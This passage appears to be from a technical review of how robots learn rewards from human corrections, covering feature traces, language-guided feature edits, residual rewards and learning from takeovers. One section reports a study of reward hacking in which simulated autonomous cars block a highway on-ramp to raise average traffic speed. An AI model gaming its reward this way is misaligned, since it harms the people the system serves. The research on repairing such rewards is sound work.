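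The researchers expect that only more, and more varied, human input can reveal the error, because a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit everything a person does. For example, if the person also presses the robot's arm down where there is no lamp, the lamp can't be the reason.

A low β̂ is also ambiguous. The person might care about something the robot can't measure, or they might have bumped into the arm, or pushed clumsily while trying to correct a feature the robot does have. Bobu and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a poor model of how people behave. Ignoring the push is right if it was a bump, but if the person has a real concern, pushing again won't help. For tasks that a person and a robot do together, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot stop and ask for clarification instead. That clarification needs to be more informative than another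 push.

### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person teaches the robot a new feature. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for several feature traces, which are movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

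A small neural network learns to give each state a value between 0 and 1 for the new feature. Its training relies on the order of the states in a trace, since a state early in the trace should have a higher value than a later one. People don't move perfectly, so the network treats this as likely, not certain:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Here φ(s) is the network's value for state s. The training also encourages all traces to start at similar values and end at similar values. In the experiments a trace averaged 39 states, which gives 741 ordered pairs. Ten traces of that length give 7,410 pairs, plus 90 comparisons between the starts and ends of different traces. These 7,500 comparisons aren't independent, because pairs from the same trace overlap heavily, but they explain how a network can learn from so few movements.

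The robot adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of 0, then returns to the push it couldn't explain. If that push lowered the total for closeness to the laptop from 0.6 to 0.2 and α is 0.5, the weight becomes −0.2 and the robot plans a path that stays farther away. Traces show what the feature is but not how much the person cares about it, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes them as purely supplementary feedback.

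Bobu and colleagues compared this method with a neural network that learned a whole reward from demonstrations. Both had two known features but lacked one that mattered. An expert provided ten traces for this method and ten demonstrations for the network. The demonstrations contained more states, but the rewards learned through traces were closer to the true reward and led to better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. A demonstration has to show both what matters and how to trade it off against everything else, and it rarely visits states that the person wants to avoid, whereas a trace begins in one.

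Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, dragging the arm with a cursor because the pandemic ruled out an in-person study. Their features were much better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.0964). That p-value is close enough to the usual threshold that a larger study might find a difference. Rewards learned with their features and an expert's corrections were also more accurate than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations.

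The researchers told these participants which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed a robot away may find it harder to work out what bothered them, and Bobu and colleagues point out that a person might not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. The researchers also helped the robot by giving its network only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature, because the network had trouble learning from both together. In the opening example, that choice would already show the robot whether the problem was the cup's location or its tilt.

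People can also teach features before anything goes wrong. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the journal version of this work, the person can teach each feature separately with traces and then show the robot how to combine them.

### Explaining what the robot is unsure about

In a feature trace, the person has to work out what the robot is missing. In the method of Merker and colleagues, described earlier, the robot names a feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations focused on it. This addresses cases where the robot has the right feature but can infer little about its weight from the person's behavior. The method can't find a feature that the robot doesn't measure, because the robot chooses from a list of candidates.

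Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

When people pass the laptop at varying distances, the product of θ (how much they care about the laptop) and β (how much attention they pay to it) is probably near 0. More demonstrations of the same kind can't show which of the two is small. Once the robot has named the laptop, it assumes that β for the laptop is high in the new demonstrations and low in the old ones, and the reverse for the other features.

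Their study with a real robot arm shows that the results depend heavily on these assumptions. Twelve people, who knew all four aims of the task, gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under each condition. The reward score runs from 0 to 1, and the table shows how much the new demonstrations changed it.

| What happened before the demonstrations | Change in reward score |
|---|---|
| The robot just asked for demonstrations | −0.018 |
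| The robot showed its current behavior | −0.016 |
| The robot named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The gain is small, and it disappears (−0.017) if the robot treats all the demonstrations alike. When the researchers applied the same assumptions about attention in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But those assumptions would be justified only after the robot had named the feature. People who had just watched the robot's behavior often misidentified what it was getting wrong.

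The explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred neither. One of those who liked watching found it easier to make a small change to an existing path, which is what a push does. The explanation always named the right feature, so the results don't show what happens when the robot asks about the wrong one.

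### Taking the correction in words

If someone says "don't spill coffee on my laptop", the robot learns directly that the laptop matters. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from researchers at MIT and New York University, describes a system called FLEX that turns such sentences into changes to the robot's list of features. A language model makes up to three edits, in this order:

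- ADD checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, the model names a new feature, such as distance to the laptop, and writes code to calculate it.
- GENERALIZE works out the purpose of the correction and widens features to match. Distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronic devices, so the robot also avoids a phone.
- MASK goes through the features one by one and removes any that the task doesn't need, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

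The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. FLEX uses the words only to decide which features matter, so if someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", the "even further" has no effect.

The researchers first tested the system on a small grid, where a robot had to avoid things such as a hot stove. Seven scenarios covered every combination of the three edits. In the scores below, 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst.

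| How the language model edits the features | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Only adds features | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Starts with a full list and only removes features | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Rewrites the whole list in one step | 0.64 | 0.99 |

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ALGAE, the method that only adds features. Methods limited to one kind of edit were bound to struggle in scenarios designed to need the others. The last row is therefore the fairer comparison, and it suggests that guiding the model through separate steps makes it more reliable. The steps still fail sometimes. In 105 separate trials of each step, ADD made the wrong change 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%.

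People's corrections can also be wrong. In a simulated arm task with five stages, the user at first sees only a bowl and mistakenly tells the robot to go near it. Later stages add a laptop and other electronics. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and continued to do well, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections for three simulated tasks: carrying coffee near electronics, a lit candle near things that burn, and a bowling ball near fragile objects. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. They rated it significantly higher than the method that only removes features on just one of these, understanding intent. Nobody in the study corrected a real arm directly, but the researchers also used the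 typed corrections to learn rewards from an expert's demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again found the intended reward.

Most people share these three preferences, so the language model could have guessed much of what participants wanted. The researchers say that FLEX breaks down when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. It also generalizes only through properties that someone has listed for each object, such as rectangular, metal and electronic for the laptop. If a person wanted the robot to avoid everything that had belonged to their grandmother, FLEX would need a label for that.

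### Changing the scene instead of the motion

Sometimes no movement of the arm can show what the person wants. If a cup on the table is too close to a laptop, pushing the robot doesn't change the distance between them. Ngui and colleagues let the person correct the scene instead. The robot repeats its motion with the same path, speed and posture while the person moves the objects until the motion is acceptable. Only the objects that moved can then explain the correction, which is why the method could single out the laptop in the earlier example, where a cup was beside it.

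Their system, FERRET, learns from these edits much as *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* learns from feature traces, but a trace can also consist of an object moving while the robot's motion stays fixed. In the version that handled both kinds of trace best, a network processes each object separately, using the object's attributes and the gripper's position relative to it. Moving the laptop 10 centimeters to the left therefore gives the network the same input for the laptop as moving the gripper 10 centimeters to the right.

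The researchers tested the FERRET version with relative positions, two FERRET versions that learn the relations between objects for themselves, and the original network for feature traces. All four learned to avoid a laptop when the arm moved. When the laptop moved instead, only the version with relative positions learned roughly the same feature as before. The other two FERRET versions marked too wide an area as dangerous, and the original network didn't have enough information about the scene.

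In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The researchers moved the arm away from the laptop with an open cup, then gave an equal number of traces with a closed cup, labeled as showing no preference. The original network learned the same feature for both cups because its input didn't include whether a cup was open. The versions that learn relations for themselves did best, with almost no error for the closed cup. They could distinguish the cups only because the researchers had decided in advance to record whether each one was open.

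## Adding a learned term to an existing reward

When a person teaches a robot a missing feature, the robot usually keeps its old reward and adds the new feature to it. It could also discard the old reward and learn a new one, or keep the existing features and adjust only their weights. These options differ in how much the robot has to learn from people.

The coffee robot's designer wrote a reward of −1 × length, while the person's reward is −1 × length − 1 × height. A robot that starts over has to learn both weights, including the one that was already right. A robot that adjusts weights, as the push update does, needs a formula that already contains height. The remaining option is to leave the old reward r as it is and learn a residual reward r_R, which accounts for the difference between it and the person's reward:

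r_person = r + r_R

Here r_R is −1 × height. If the old reward is a weighted sum whose terms and weights the robot can access, adding r_R is the same as changing the weight on height from 0 to −1. A residual is more useful when the robot can't separate the old reward into weighted terms, perhaps because it is a page of code or a neural network, or when there is no written reward, only a policy that copies demonstrations.

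(A residual policy is something else. It adds a learned correction to the robot's actions, as in *Res-HIL* (2026), and a later section covers it.)

### Inferring the difference from takeovers

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, learn a residual from takeovers. Their method, MEReQ, starts with a policy that already does the task well. A person supervises the robot and takes over when it does something they dislike. The method assumes that

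r_person = r + θ_R · f_R

where f_R lists the features whose weights may need to change and θ_R contains the changes, all of which start at zero.

MEReQ applies the noisily rational model to what the person does while in control, and looks for the θ_R that makes those actions most probable. The slope of the log probability is

(feature totals in the person's segments) − (feature totals expected from the current policy over the same number of steps)

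The robot estimates the second part by running its current policy in a simulator. Suppose the person controls the coffee arm for 20 steps and keeps the cup at an average height of 0.3, for a total of 6. In simulation, the robot's policy averages 0.8, or 16 over 20 steps. The slope is 6 − 16 = −10, and with a step size of 0.05 the weight on height falls from 0 to −0.5. If the updated policy averages 0.5, the next slope is −4 and the weight falls to −0.7. These updates stop once the slope is close to zero. The robot then works under supervision again, and the whole process ends when the intervention rate falls below a chosen threshold.

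Unlike a push, a takeover contains a stretch of the person's own behavior. But the person starts from wherever the robot left the arm, so the first steps of a takeover may show the cup held high even though the person is trying to lower it. The simulated average comes from the policy's ordinary runs, so the difference between it and the takeovers may partly reflect where takeovers happen rather than what the person wants.

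### Updating the policy without the old reward

The robot now has to find a good policy for r + r_R, although it may not know r. Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Q-Learning*, showed that the old policy contains enough information to do this. They assume that the old policy is itself noisily rational:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / α) / Z(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect after taking action a in state s, including a bonus for keeping its behavior varied. The temperature α says how random the policy is, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

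Q(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + α log Z(s)

So the policy's probabilities determine Q except for a constant in each state, and that constant doesn't affect which action is better. Li and colleagues define Q_R as the new task's Q minus the old one. The old reward is part of both, so it cancels, and so do the constants. If both policies have the same temperature and the old reward keeps its full weight, what remains is

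Q_R(s, a) ← r_R(s, a) + γ E[α log Σ π(a′ | s′) exp(Q_R(s′, a′) / α)]

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, E averages over the possible next states, and γ is the discount factor. The new policy is the old one, reweighted:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp(Q_R(s, a) / α)

Suppose the coffee arm first lifts the cup or keeps it low. If it lifts the cup, it then either stays high or comes back down. The residual reward is −2 for staying high and 0 for everything else, and α and γ are both 1.

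| Choice | Old probability | Q_R | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| After lifting: stay high | 0.90 | −2 | 0.55 |
| After lifting: come down | 0.10 | 0 | 0.45 |
| At the start: lift the cup | 0.80 | −1.51 | 0.47 |
| At the start: keep it low | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |

Lifting the cup has no penalty of its own, but its Q_R is log(0.9 × e⁻² + 0.1 × 1) = −1.51 because it often leads to staying high. The chance that the arm lifts the cup and keeps it high falls from 72% to 26%, and the calculation never uses the old reward.

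The old policy's temperature is usually unknown, so the designer has to choose it by trial and error. This choice also sets how heavily the old behavior is weighted relative to the new term.

This method is closely related to a common way of fine-tuning policies, which penalizes the new policy for drifting from the old one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Residual Policy Gradient* that training with this penalty is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the old and new rewards, provided that the old policy is optimal in the noisy sense and has the right temperature. The equivalence doesn't guarantee that training will work. When Li and colleagues added a penalty of this kind to the reward for a simulated parking task, a standard learning algorithm failed to find a policy that could park.

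### Highway lanes and wine bottles

Chen and colleagues tested MEReQ on two tasks. In the first, a simulated car drove along a three-lane highway. The old reward gave −0.5 for a collision and up to 0.4 for speed, and the expert's reward also gave up to 0.5 for being in the rightmost lane. In the second, a robot arm pushed a wine bottle to a goal. The old policy might push it at any height, but the expert wanted it pushed near the bottom so that it wouldn't tip over.

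In the main tests, the expert was also a program, trained on the old reward plus the extra term. The researchers wrote rules for when it should take over. In the bottle task, it could take over when the tool had been more than 3 cm above the table for five steps and the bottle was still far from the goal. They ran each method with eight random seeds and counted how many steps of expert control each needed to bring the intervention rate down to each target.

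| Task and target rate | MEReQ | MEReQ, takeovers only | Whole reward, starting from the old policy | Whole reward, starting from a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 0.05 | 2,252 | 1,990 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
| Highway, 0.10 | 1,201 | 1,043 | 1,612 | 2,871 |
| Highway, 0.15 | 933 | 965 | 1,336 | 2,005 |
| Bottle, 0.05 | 2,342 | 3,338 | 2,976 | 5,298 |
| Bottle, 0.10 | 2,213 | 2,621 | 2,636 | 4,536 |
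| Bottle, 0.15 | 2,002 | 2,159 | 2,618 | 4,419 |

The full version of MEReQ also learns from steps in which the expert did not intervene, treating silence as approval. The next section examines this assumption. In all six rows, this version needed fewer expert steps than the methods that learn the whole reward. But its 95% confidence interval overlaps that of the better whole-reward method in every row except the highway at 0.05. Without the silent steps, MEReQ needed more expert steps than that method for the bottle at 0.05. So the residual reduced the expert's effort in most cases, but the bottle results depend a good deal on the silent steps.

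The total reward in the bottle-pushing runs shows a similar pattern. The researchers compared policies that had reached an intervention rate of 0.10 and scored each run with the expert's reward.

| Policy | Mean trajectory reward |
|---|---|
| Expert | −115.9 |
| MEReQ | −140.5 |
| HG-DAgger, starting from the old policy's behavior | −157.5 |
| MEReQ, takeovers only | −184.7 |
| Whole reward, starting from the old policy | −214.1 |

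MEReQ came closest to the expert. HG-DAgger, which copies the expert's actions and learns no reward, was the best competing method and beat the version of MEReQ that used only takeovers.

The researchers then repeated both tasks with a human expert, who controlled the simulated car with a keyboard and a real robot arm with a six-axis mouse. To reach the target intervention rate of 0.05, MEReQ needed an average of 654 steps of human control on the highway, compared with 1,270 for the better whole-reward method. On the bottle task, it needed 423, compared with 564. Each average comes from only three runs. The 95% intervals overlap slightly for the bottle and come close to overlapping for the highway, and the human trials didn't include HG-DAgger. These results show that the method can work on a real arm, but they are weak evidence about how much effort it saves.

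### What the method assumes

In all these tests, the old reward was correct except for one missing term. MEReQ is designed for that situation, but real handcrafted rewards often have several faults at once.

Residual Q-learning also assumes that the old policy is close to optimal for some reward. If the policy is clumsy, the method treats its mistakes as preferences. Li and colleagues tested this in the parking task, where the extra requirement was not to touch the lines of the parking space. They started from a policy trained on the true parking reward and from a poor imitation of that policy.

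| Old policy | Parked successfully, before and after | Stayed off the lines, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 99% → 99% | 58% → 96% |
| Poor imitation | 71% → 84% | 11% → 66% |

The poor policy improved even at parking, probably because staying inside the lines helps a car find the space, but it still performed much worse than the good one. The old policy also has to behave sensibly in the states the new policy will visit, and a policy that has only copied demonstrations may not. Li and colleagues suggest including obvious parts of the original task, such as avoiding collisions, in the added reward.

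The designer must also supply the list of features in f_R, so MEReQ can misread takeovers that concern a feature missing from the list, just as the robots in the previous section misread pushes. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes an approach that needs no such list. The residual reward is −1 for any step where a person presses the emergency stop, and residual Q-learning updates the policy to avoid such steps. This requires much less from the designer, but a stop shows only that something was wrong, not what the person would have preferred.

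Finally, MEReQ needs a simulator both to estimate the policy's average features and to retrain the policy, which causes delays between rounds of supervision. *Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids the retraining. The robot samples possible action sequences while it works and scores each one by the added reward plus the old policy's log probability. The method made a champion-level racing program obey additional constraints in the video game *Gran Turismo Sport*. The robot still has to predict what its actions will do, so it needs a model of the dynamics in place of the training simulator, and it may have to learn that model.

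### Errors that nobody corrects

Keeping the old reward also keeps its mistakes until someone corrects them. Suppose the coffee robot's old reward ignores laptops, and its old policy carries the cup over a laptop 95% of the time when that is the shorter route. The person supervises the robot in a kitchen without a laptop and teaches it to keep the cup low. Time spent over a laptop is zero in both the person's segments and the simulated runs of that kitchen, so the slope for this feature is 0 − 0 and its residual weight stays at 0. When a laptop appears later, the added term does not penalize carrying the cup over it. If both routes keep the cup equally low, the robot still takes the one over the laptop 95% of the time.

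This error doesn't show up in the intervention rate, because nobody had a reason to intervene. Even a visible error can remain, because with a threshold of 0.05, training can stop while the person still has to take over for 4 steps in every 100.

Learning a whole new reward from the same takeovers wouldn't fix this, because those takeovers contain no information about laptops. A residual method relies on the old reward wherever people haven't corrected it, but a robot that tracked its uncertainty, as in inverse reward design, could at least detect that it lacks this information.

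Trust in the old reward is also the main argument for using a residual. People rarely demonstrate what a robot should do just before a crash, so a reward learned only from their takeovers might give collisions almost no weight. A residual keeps the old reward's collision penalty, so no one has to teach it again. Whether a residual is better than learning a new reward from scratch therefore depends on which parts of the old reward are right.

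### Learning the residual from comparisons

People can also teach a residual by comparing behaviors. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, combine an existing reward r⁰ with a neural network r′:

r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

A person or a program picks the better of two short clips of the robot. The network then learns to make these choices probable under the noisily rational model with two options.

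In most of the experiments, a program made the comparisons using the true reward. On a simulated task in which an arm presses a button, the program also gave some wrong answers deliberately. With 10% of the answers wrong, a robot that learned its whole reward from comparisons succeeded 16% of the time, while one that added a residual to a handwritten reward succeeded 99% of the time. With 15% wrong, the figures were 2% and 46%. The handwritten reward still guides the robot when the feedback is bad. Five volunteers also made 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the robot with the residual learned faster there too.

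The residual worked even when the old reward had its sign reversed, so that it penalized progress. The network receives the old reward as an input and can learn to cancel it, but the network's output is limited to between −1 and 1. If the old reward gives a harmful state 5 points more than a safe one, the network can lower the first by 1 and raise the second by 1, which still leaves the harmful state 3 points ahead. Cao and colleagues therefore scale down old rewards that vary too widely. This lets the network offset typical values, though a rare state could still have a reward too extreme to offset.

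The old rewards in these tests were mostly incomplete, such as one that measured only the distance between the robot's hand and the object. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies rewards that lead to actively bad behavior. In one simulation, rewarding autonomous cars for the average speed of traffic leads them to block a highway on-ramp, because the cars on the highway go faster when nobody can merge.

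Comparing two clips from this policy may not help much, since both may show a blocked ramp. Their method instead compares the policy's clips with those of a reference policy, which can be mediocre as long as it behaves differently. It also restricts how the residual changes the reward. Suppose the old reward gives a blocked ramp 5 points and ordinary merging 3, and the person prefers the merging. Adding 3 points to merging would fix the order, but it could place mediocre driving above better driving that nobody has compared yet. The training therefore favors subtracting points from the blocked ramp. Where the old reward already ranks clips as the person does, the training favors leaving it unchanged. Both restrictions weaken over time, in case the old reward needs other changes.

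The researchers tested this method on traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and a small gardening puzzle. In all four, it matched or beat every competing method, including the one by Cao and colleagues. Without the restrictions on the residual, it did worse and was less stable. A program generated the comparisons, and each result is an average of only three runs. In the insulin task, further training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the repair had not removed every error.

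Takeovers may already provide some of the contrast that the reference policy is meant to supply, because the person shows a different way to handle a situation the robot was handling badly. But the person chooses when to take over, whereas this method collects comparisons from each new policy.

Other recent work changes where the base reward and its correction come from. In *CoRe* (2026), a language model writes the reward and a vision-language model's preferences train the residual. This saves human effort, but the residual may not correct a mistake that both models make. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a learned reward model fixed and lets outside corrections lower the reward only for particular kinds of behavior. This limits side effects, but lowering the reward doesn't specify what the robot should do instead.

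### Which parts to keep fixed

A residual leaves the old reward's formula unchanged, but it can still override any part of it. If exceeding a safe force costs 10 points and the learned term adds 12 for pressing hard, the robot will press too hard. A designer who wants a limit to hold whatever people teach the robot has to take it out of the reward and make it a constraint:

maximize r + r_R, using only motions whose force stays below F_max

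If force limits are enforced outside the learned reward, no learned weight can make an excessive force worthwhile. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) applies the controller's limits after the learned correction, and the robot learns from the action it carried out instead of the one it requested. In *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026), the learned part can only shift the position the arm aims for, while the original policy still controls the arm's stiffness. The arm can press harder when the task requires it, as long as the force stays below the level that triggers a stop.

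Joint limits are good candidates for constraints because they are physical limits of the robot that preferences can't change. The goal of the task should also be protected, but in the reward rather than as a constraint, because corrections may contain no evidence of it, as in Jeon and colleagues' rug example. The cup's height and its distance from people are better learned, because people differ about them and can easily show what they prefer.

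Force limits are harder to set, because the right limit depends on what the robot is touching. If the designer sets F_max at 15 newtons and a jar lid needs 20, no correction can teach the robot to close the jar. When a person takes over through the robot's own controls, the limit may apply to them too. The recorded force would then never exceed 15 newtons, so the data would not show that the limit is wrong.

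If the person instead closes the lid by hand while the robot measures the force, a method like MEReQ has a different problem. The person applies 20 newtons in the recorded segments and the robot's policy can't exceed 15, so the difference never disappears. With a step size of 0.1, each update adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the weight on force, but the lid gets no closer to closing. If the robot uses the same weight when it picks up an egg, it may squeeze as hard as the limit allows. If no weight can remove the difference, that is a reason to stop learning and ask someone who is authorized to change the limit.

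A limit that is too high is less of a problem, because people can still teach the robot to use less force. If the limit is 40 newtons and a person prefers 10, the residual can penalize any force above 10. A designer who is unsure therefore has reason to fix only the force the robot must never exceed, and let people teach it how gentle to be below that. Until they do, only the old reward keeps the robot from gripping an egg with 40 newtons.

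## What the timing and content of a takeover reveal

A robot can learn more from a takeover than from a push. The log records what the person did while in control, when they stepped in, when they handed control back, and how long they watched without touching anything. Learning from the timing as well as the motion requires an assumption about why the person took over.

### One log, four readings

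Suppose the coffee arm is climbing to a planned height of 40 cm. A person takes over twice, and each time the robot keeps the height where the person leaves it.

| Second | In control | Cup's height |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot | 30 cm |
| 2 | Robot | 34 cm |
| 3 | Robot | 38 cm |
| 4 | Person | 25 cm |
| 5 | Person | 6 cm |
| 6 | Robot | 6 cm |
| 7 | Person | 14 cm |
| 8 | Robot | 14 cm |

The person may have stepped in at second 4 because they preferred a lower path, because they thought the robot was about to fail, or because they didn't know what it would do next. At second 7 they may have been fixing their own correction because they had lowered the cup further than they meant to. If the robot learns from pairs in which one behavior is better than another, the pairs depend on how it interprets these interventions.

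| What the takeover meant | Training pairs from the log |
|---|---|
| "I prefer this path" | 25 cm is better than the planned 40; 6 is better than 40; 14 is better than 6 |
| "This was about to fail" | 30 cm is better than 34; 34 is better than 38 |
| "I was unsure what it would do" | 25 cm is better than the height the person expected, which isn't in the log |
| "I am repairing my last correction" | 14 cm is better than 6; the pair that favors 6 over 40 is unreliable |

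If the person feared that the arm would climb to 60 cm, the takeover shows that they prefer 25 cm over 60 cm, but not how they rank 40 cm. The form of the reward also limits which preferences the robot can represent. With a single weight on height, it can't rank both 25 cm above 40 cm and 14 cm above 6 cm, because the first requires lower to be better and the second requires higher to be better. A reward that peaks somewhere in between fits both.

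### Learning from the steps nobody corrected

HG-DAgger copies what the person does during takeovers and discards the rest of the log. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argued in *Learning from Interventions* that the discarded part also contains feedback. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that the person leaves the robot alone while its behavior is good enough and takes over as soon as it isn't. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) tested the method further in *Expert Intervention Learning* and examined what happens when the expert is inconsistent.

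The robot learns a score S(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and always takes the action with the highest score. The log puts three kinds of constraint on S:

- S(s, a) ≥ B for steps the robot took without a takeover soon afterward
- S(s, a) < B for the robot's last steps before a takeover
- S(s, a) > S(s, a′) for steps the person took, where a′ is any other action

The threshold B is set to 0. Training penalizes each violation by its size. If the robot currently gives −0.3 to a step that nobody corrected, the penalty is 0.3, and if it gives 0.5 to a step just before a takeover, the penalty is 0.5. S only has to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, so it isn't a reward in the usual sense.

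The researchers tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short steering plans. Each plan covered 15 steps, so they marked the last 15 steps before every takeover as bad, reasoning that the car had usually been planning its mistake for about that long. A human expert supervised the car as it took a sharp right turn. The table shows how many steps each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and how jerky its steering was at the end of training.

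| Method | Steps under human control | All steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | | | 0.0114 |

On the real car, the uncorrected steps made the driving smoother but didn't help the car avoid collisions any sooner. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, so its car weaved. In simulation, Expert Intervention Learning needed fewer samples than HG-DAgger to reach the same quality of driving. Spencer and colleagues also show that a robot that copies only takeovers may learn to recover perfectly without ever learning to avoid the situations that require recovery.

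The expert in the real test had instructions to intervene as consistently as possible. Most people supervising a robot won't have that training, and their threshold for intervening may depend on what they think the robot is about to do.

### What the person expected the robot to do

A supervisor usually has to decide before seeing the robot's next action. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore model the decision as a comparison between what the person would do and what they expect from the robot:

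P(takeover | s) = average over a of Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̂(s) − c)

Here a is the action the person would take, and Q(s, a) is its value, the total reward expected to follow. Q̂(s) is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is 0.98.

In their example, a robot moves quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding the jar is worth 2, breaking a glass jar is worth −4, knocking over a plastic one is worth 1, and c is 1.

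| What the person believes | Q̂ | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The jar is glass, and the robot will hit it half the time | −1 | 98% |
| The jar is plastic, and the robot will hit it half the time | 1.5 | 31% |
| The jar is glass, and the robot will hit it 5% of the time | 1.7 | 24% |

This calculation doesn't use the robot's actual next action. The robot may have been about to steer clear in all three cases, so a person may take over only because they don't know the robot well.

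The robot knows neither the person's values nor their expectations. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person is noisily rational, which lets them replace differences in value with differences in log probability:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s)

where π_h is the person's own policy. They train one neural network to represent π_h and another to represent what the person expects from the robot. Half of the training loss measures how well the two networks together predict whether the person takes over at each step, and the other half measures how well the first predicts the person's actions. The robot then uses the first network as its policy and discards the other. It never learns an explicit reward.

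The method also learns from times when the person doesn't take over. It infers only that taking over didn't seem worth the effort, which is a weaker conclusion than that the person approved.

On a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, while methods that copied actions barely improved. MILE also did best or tied for best in every simulated task, but its own formula determined when the simulated people intervened. A study with ten real people gives better evidence about the formula, which predicted their takeovers more accurately than either a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a constant prediction of no takeover.

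Participants had first watched the robot make three attempts, so they had some idea of what to expect. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that the method assumes people have an accurate picture of the robot. Their formula also uses only the current state, although people may watch a problem develop for several seconds before they act.

### Preferences from before and after the takeover

Wang and Fitzgerald use that history. They turn each takeover into pairs like those from the coffee log, and train a value function V so that the better behavior in each pair probably has the higher value:

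P(x is better than y) = Φ((V(x) − V(y)) / σ)

σ measures how noisy the comparisons are. Pairs after the takeover compare the corrected motion with the rest of the robot's plan, either as two averages or at 30 matching points. Pairs before the takeover rely on a guess about what the person was thinking. One version assumes that V fell at every step until the person stepped in. Another assumes that V rose to a peak and then fell, and estimates when the peak came.

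They tested these ideas on the 876 corrections mentioned earlier, which people made to an arm placing blocks in holes. The first test was to infer where the person wanted the block. For every square centimeter of a 40 × 60 cm area, the program calculated how well the pairs would fit if that were the goal. The scores below measure how far the resulting probabilities were from the right answer, where 0 is perfect. The second test was to predict how many seconds remained until the takeover.

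| Source of the pairs | Goal error, linear V | Goal error, nonlinear V | Forecast error, nonlinear V |
|---|---|---|---|
| After: average of the whole motion | 1.704 | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After: 30 matching points | 1.574 | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before: value falls throughout | 2.095 | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before: value rises, then falls | 2.570 | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

What people did after taking over best predicted where they wanted the block, and what they had watched beforehand best predicted when they would step in. A model with a separate value function for each kind of pair did about as well on both tests as the better of these two predictors. It also beat a version of MILE that Wang and Fitzgerald had adapted to learn values instead of a policy. When they shuffled the order of the values leading up to a takeover, forecasts got significantly worse for five of the six models, so the sequence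 matters as well as the final state. Most of the models worked about as well on people whose corrections were not in their training data.

The nonlinear models, which were small neural networks, did better than weighted sums in every row, by a factor of more than 20 in one. Many correction methods use weighted sums, so they may have the same weakness. But the features here described motion relative to a possible goal, such as whether the arm was heading straight for it, and a preference about a cup's height may well be simpler.

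The value functions also relied on information that a robot in a kitchen would lack. During training, the program adjusted V to make the true goal the most probable one, so somebody had to know the true goals. The forecasts covered only motions that ended in a takeover, so they didn't test whether the models could recognize that no takeover was coming. Most importantly, Wang and Fitzgerald never used the learned values to control a robot, so their results don't show whether a robot that maximized V would behave better or need fewer corrections.

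### When people decided to step in

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first reported the experiment that produced the corrections, with 60 participants. The later papers describe 120. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a colored shape in the matching hole and could grab the arm at any time. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following a script. Without intervention, it would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. Its motion was legible (exaggerated so that an observer can tell early where it is going), predictable (short and efficient) or deliberately misleading.

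The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and overlook its mistakes. They found the reverse.

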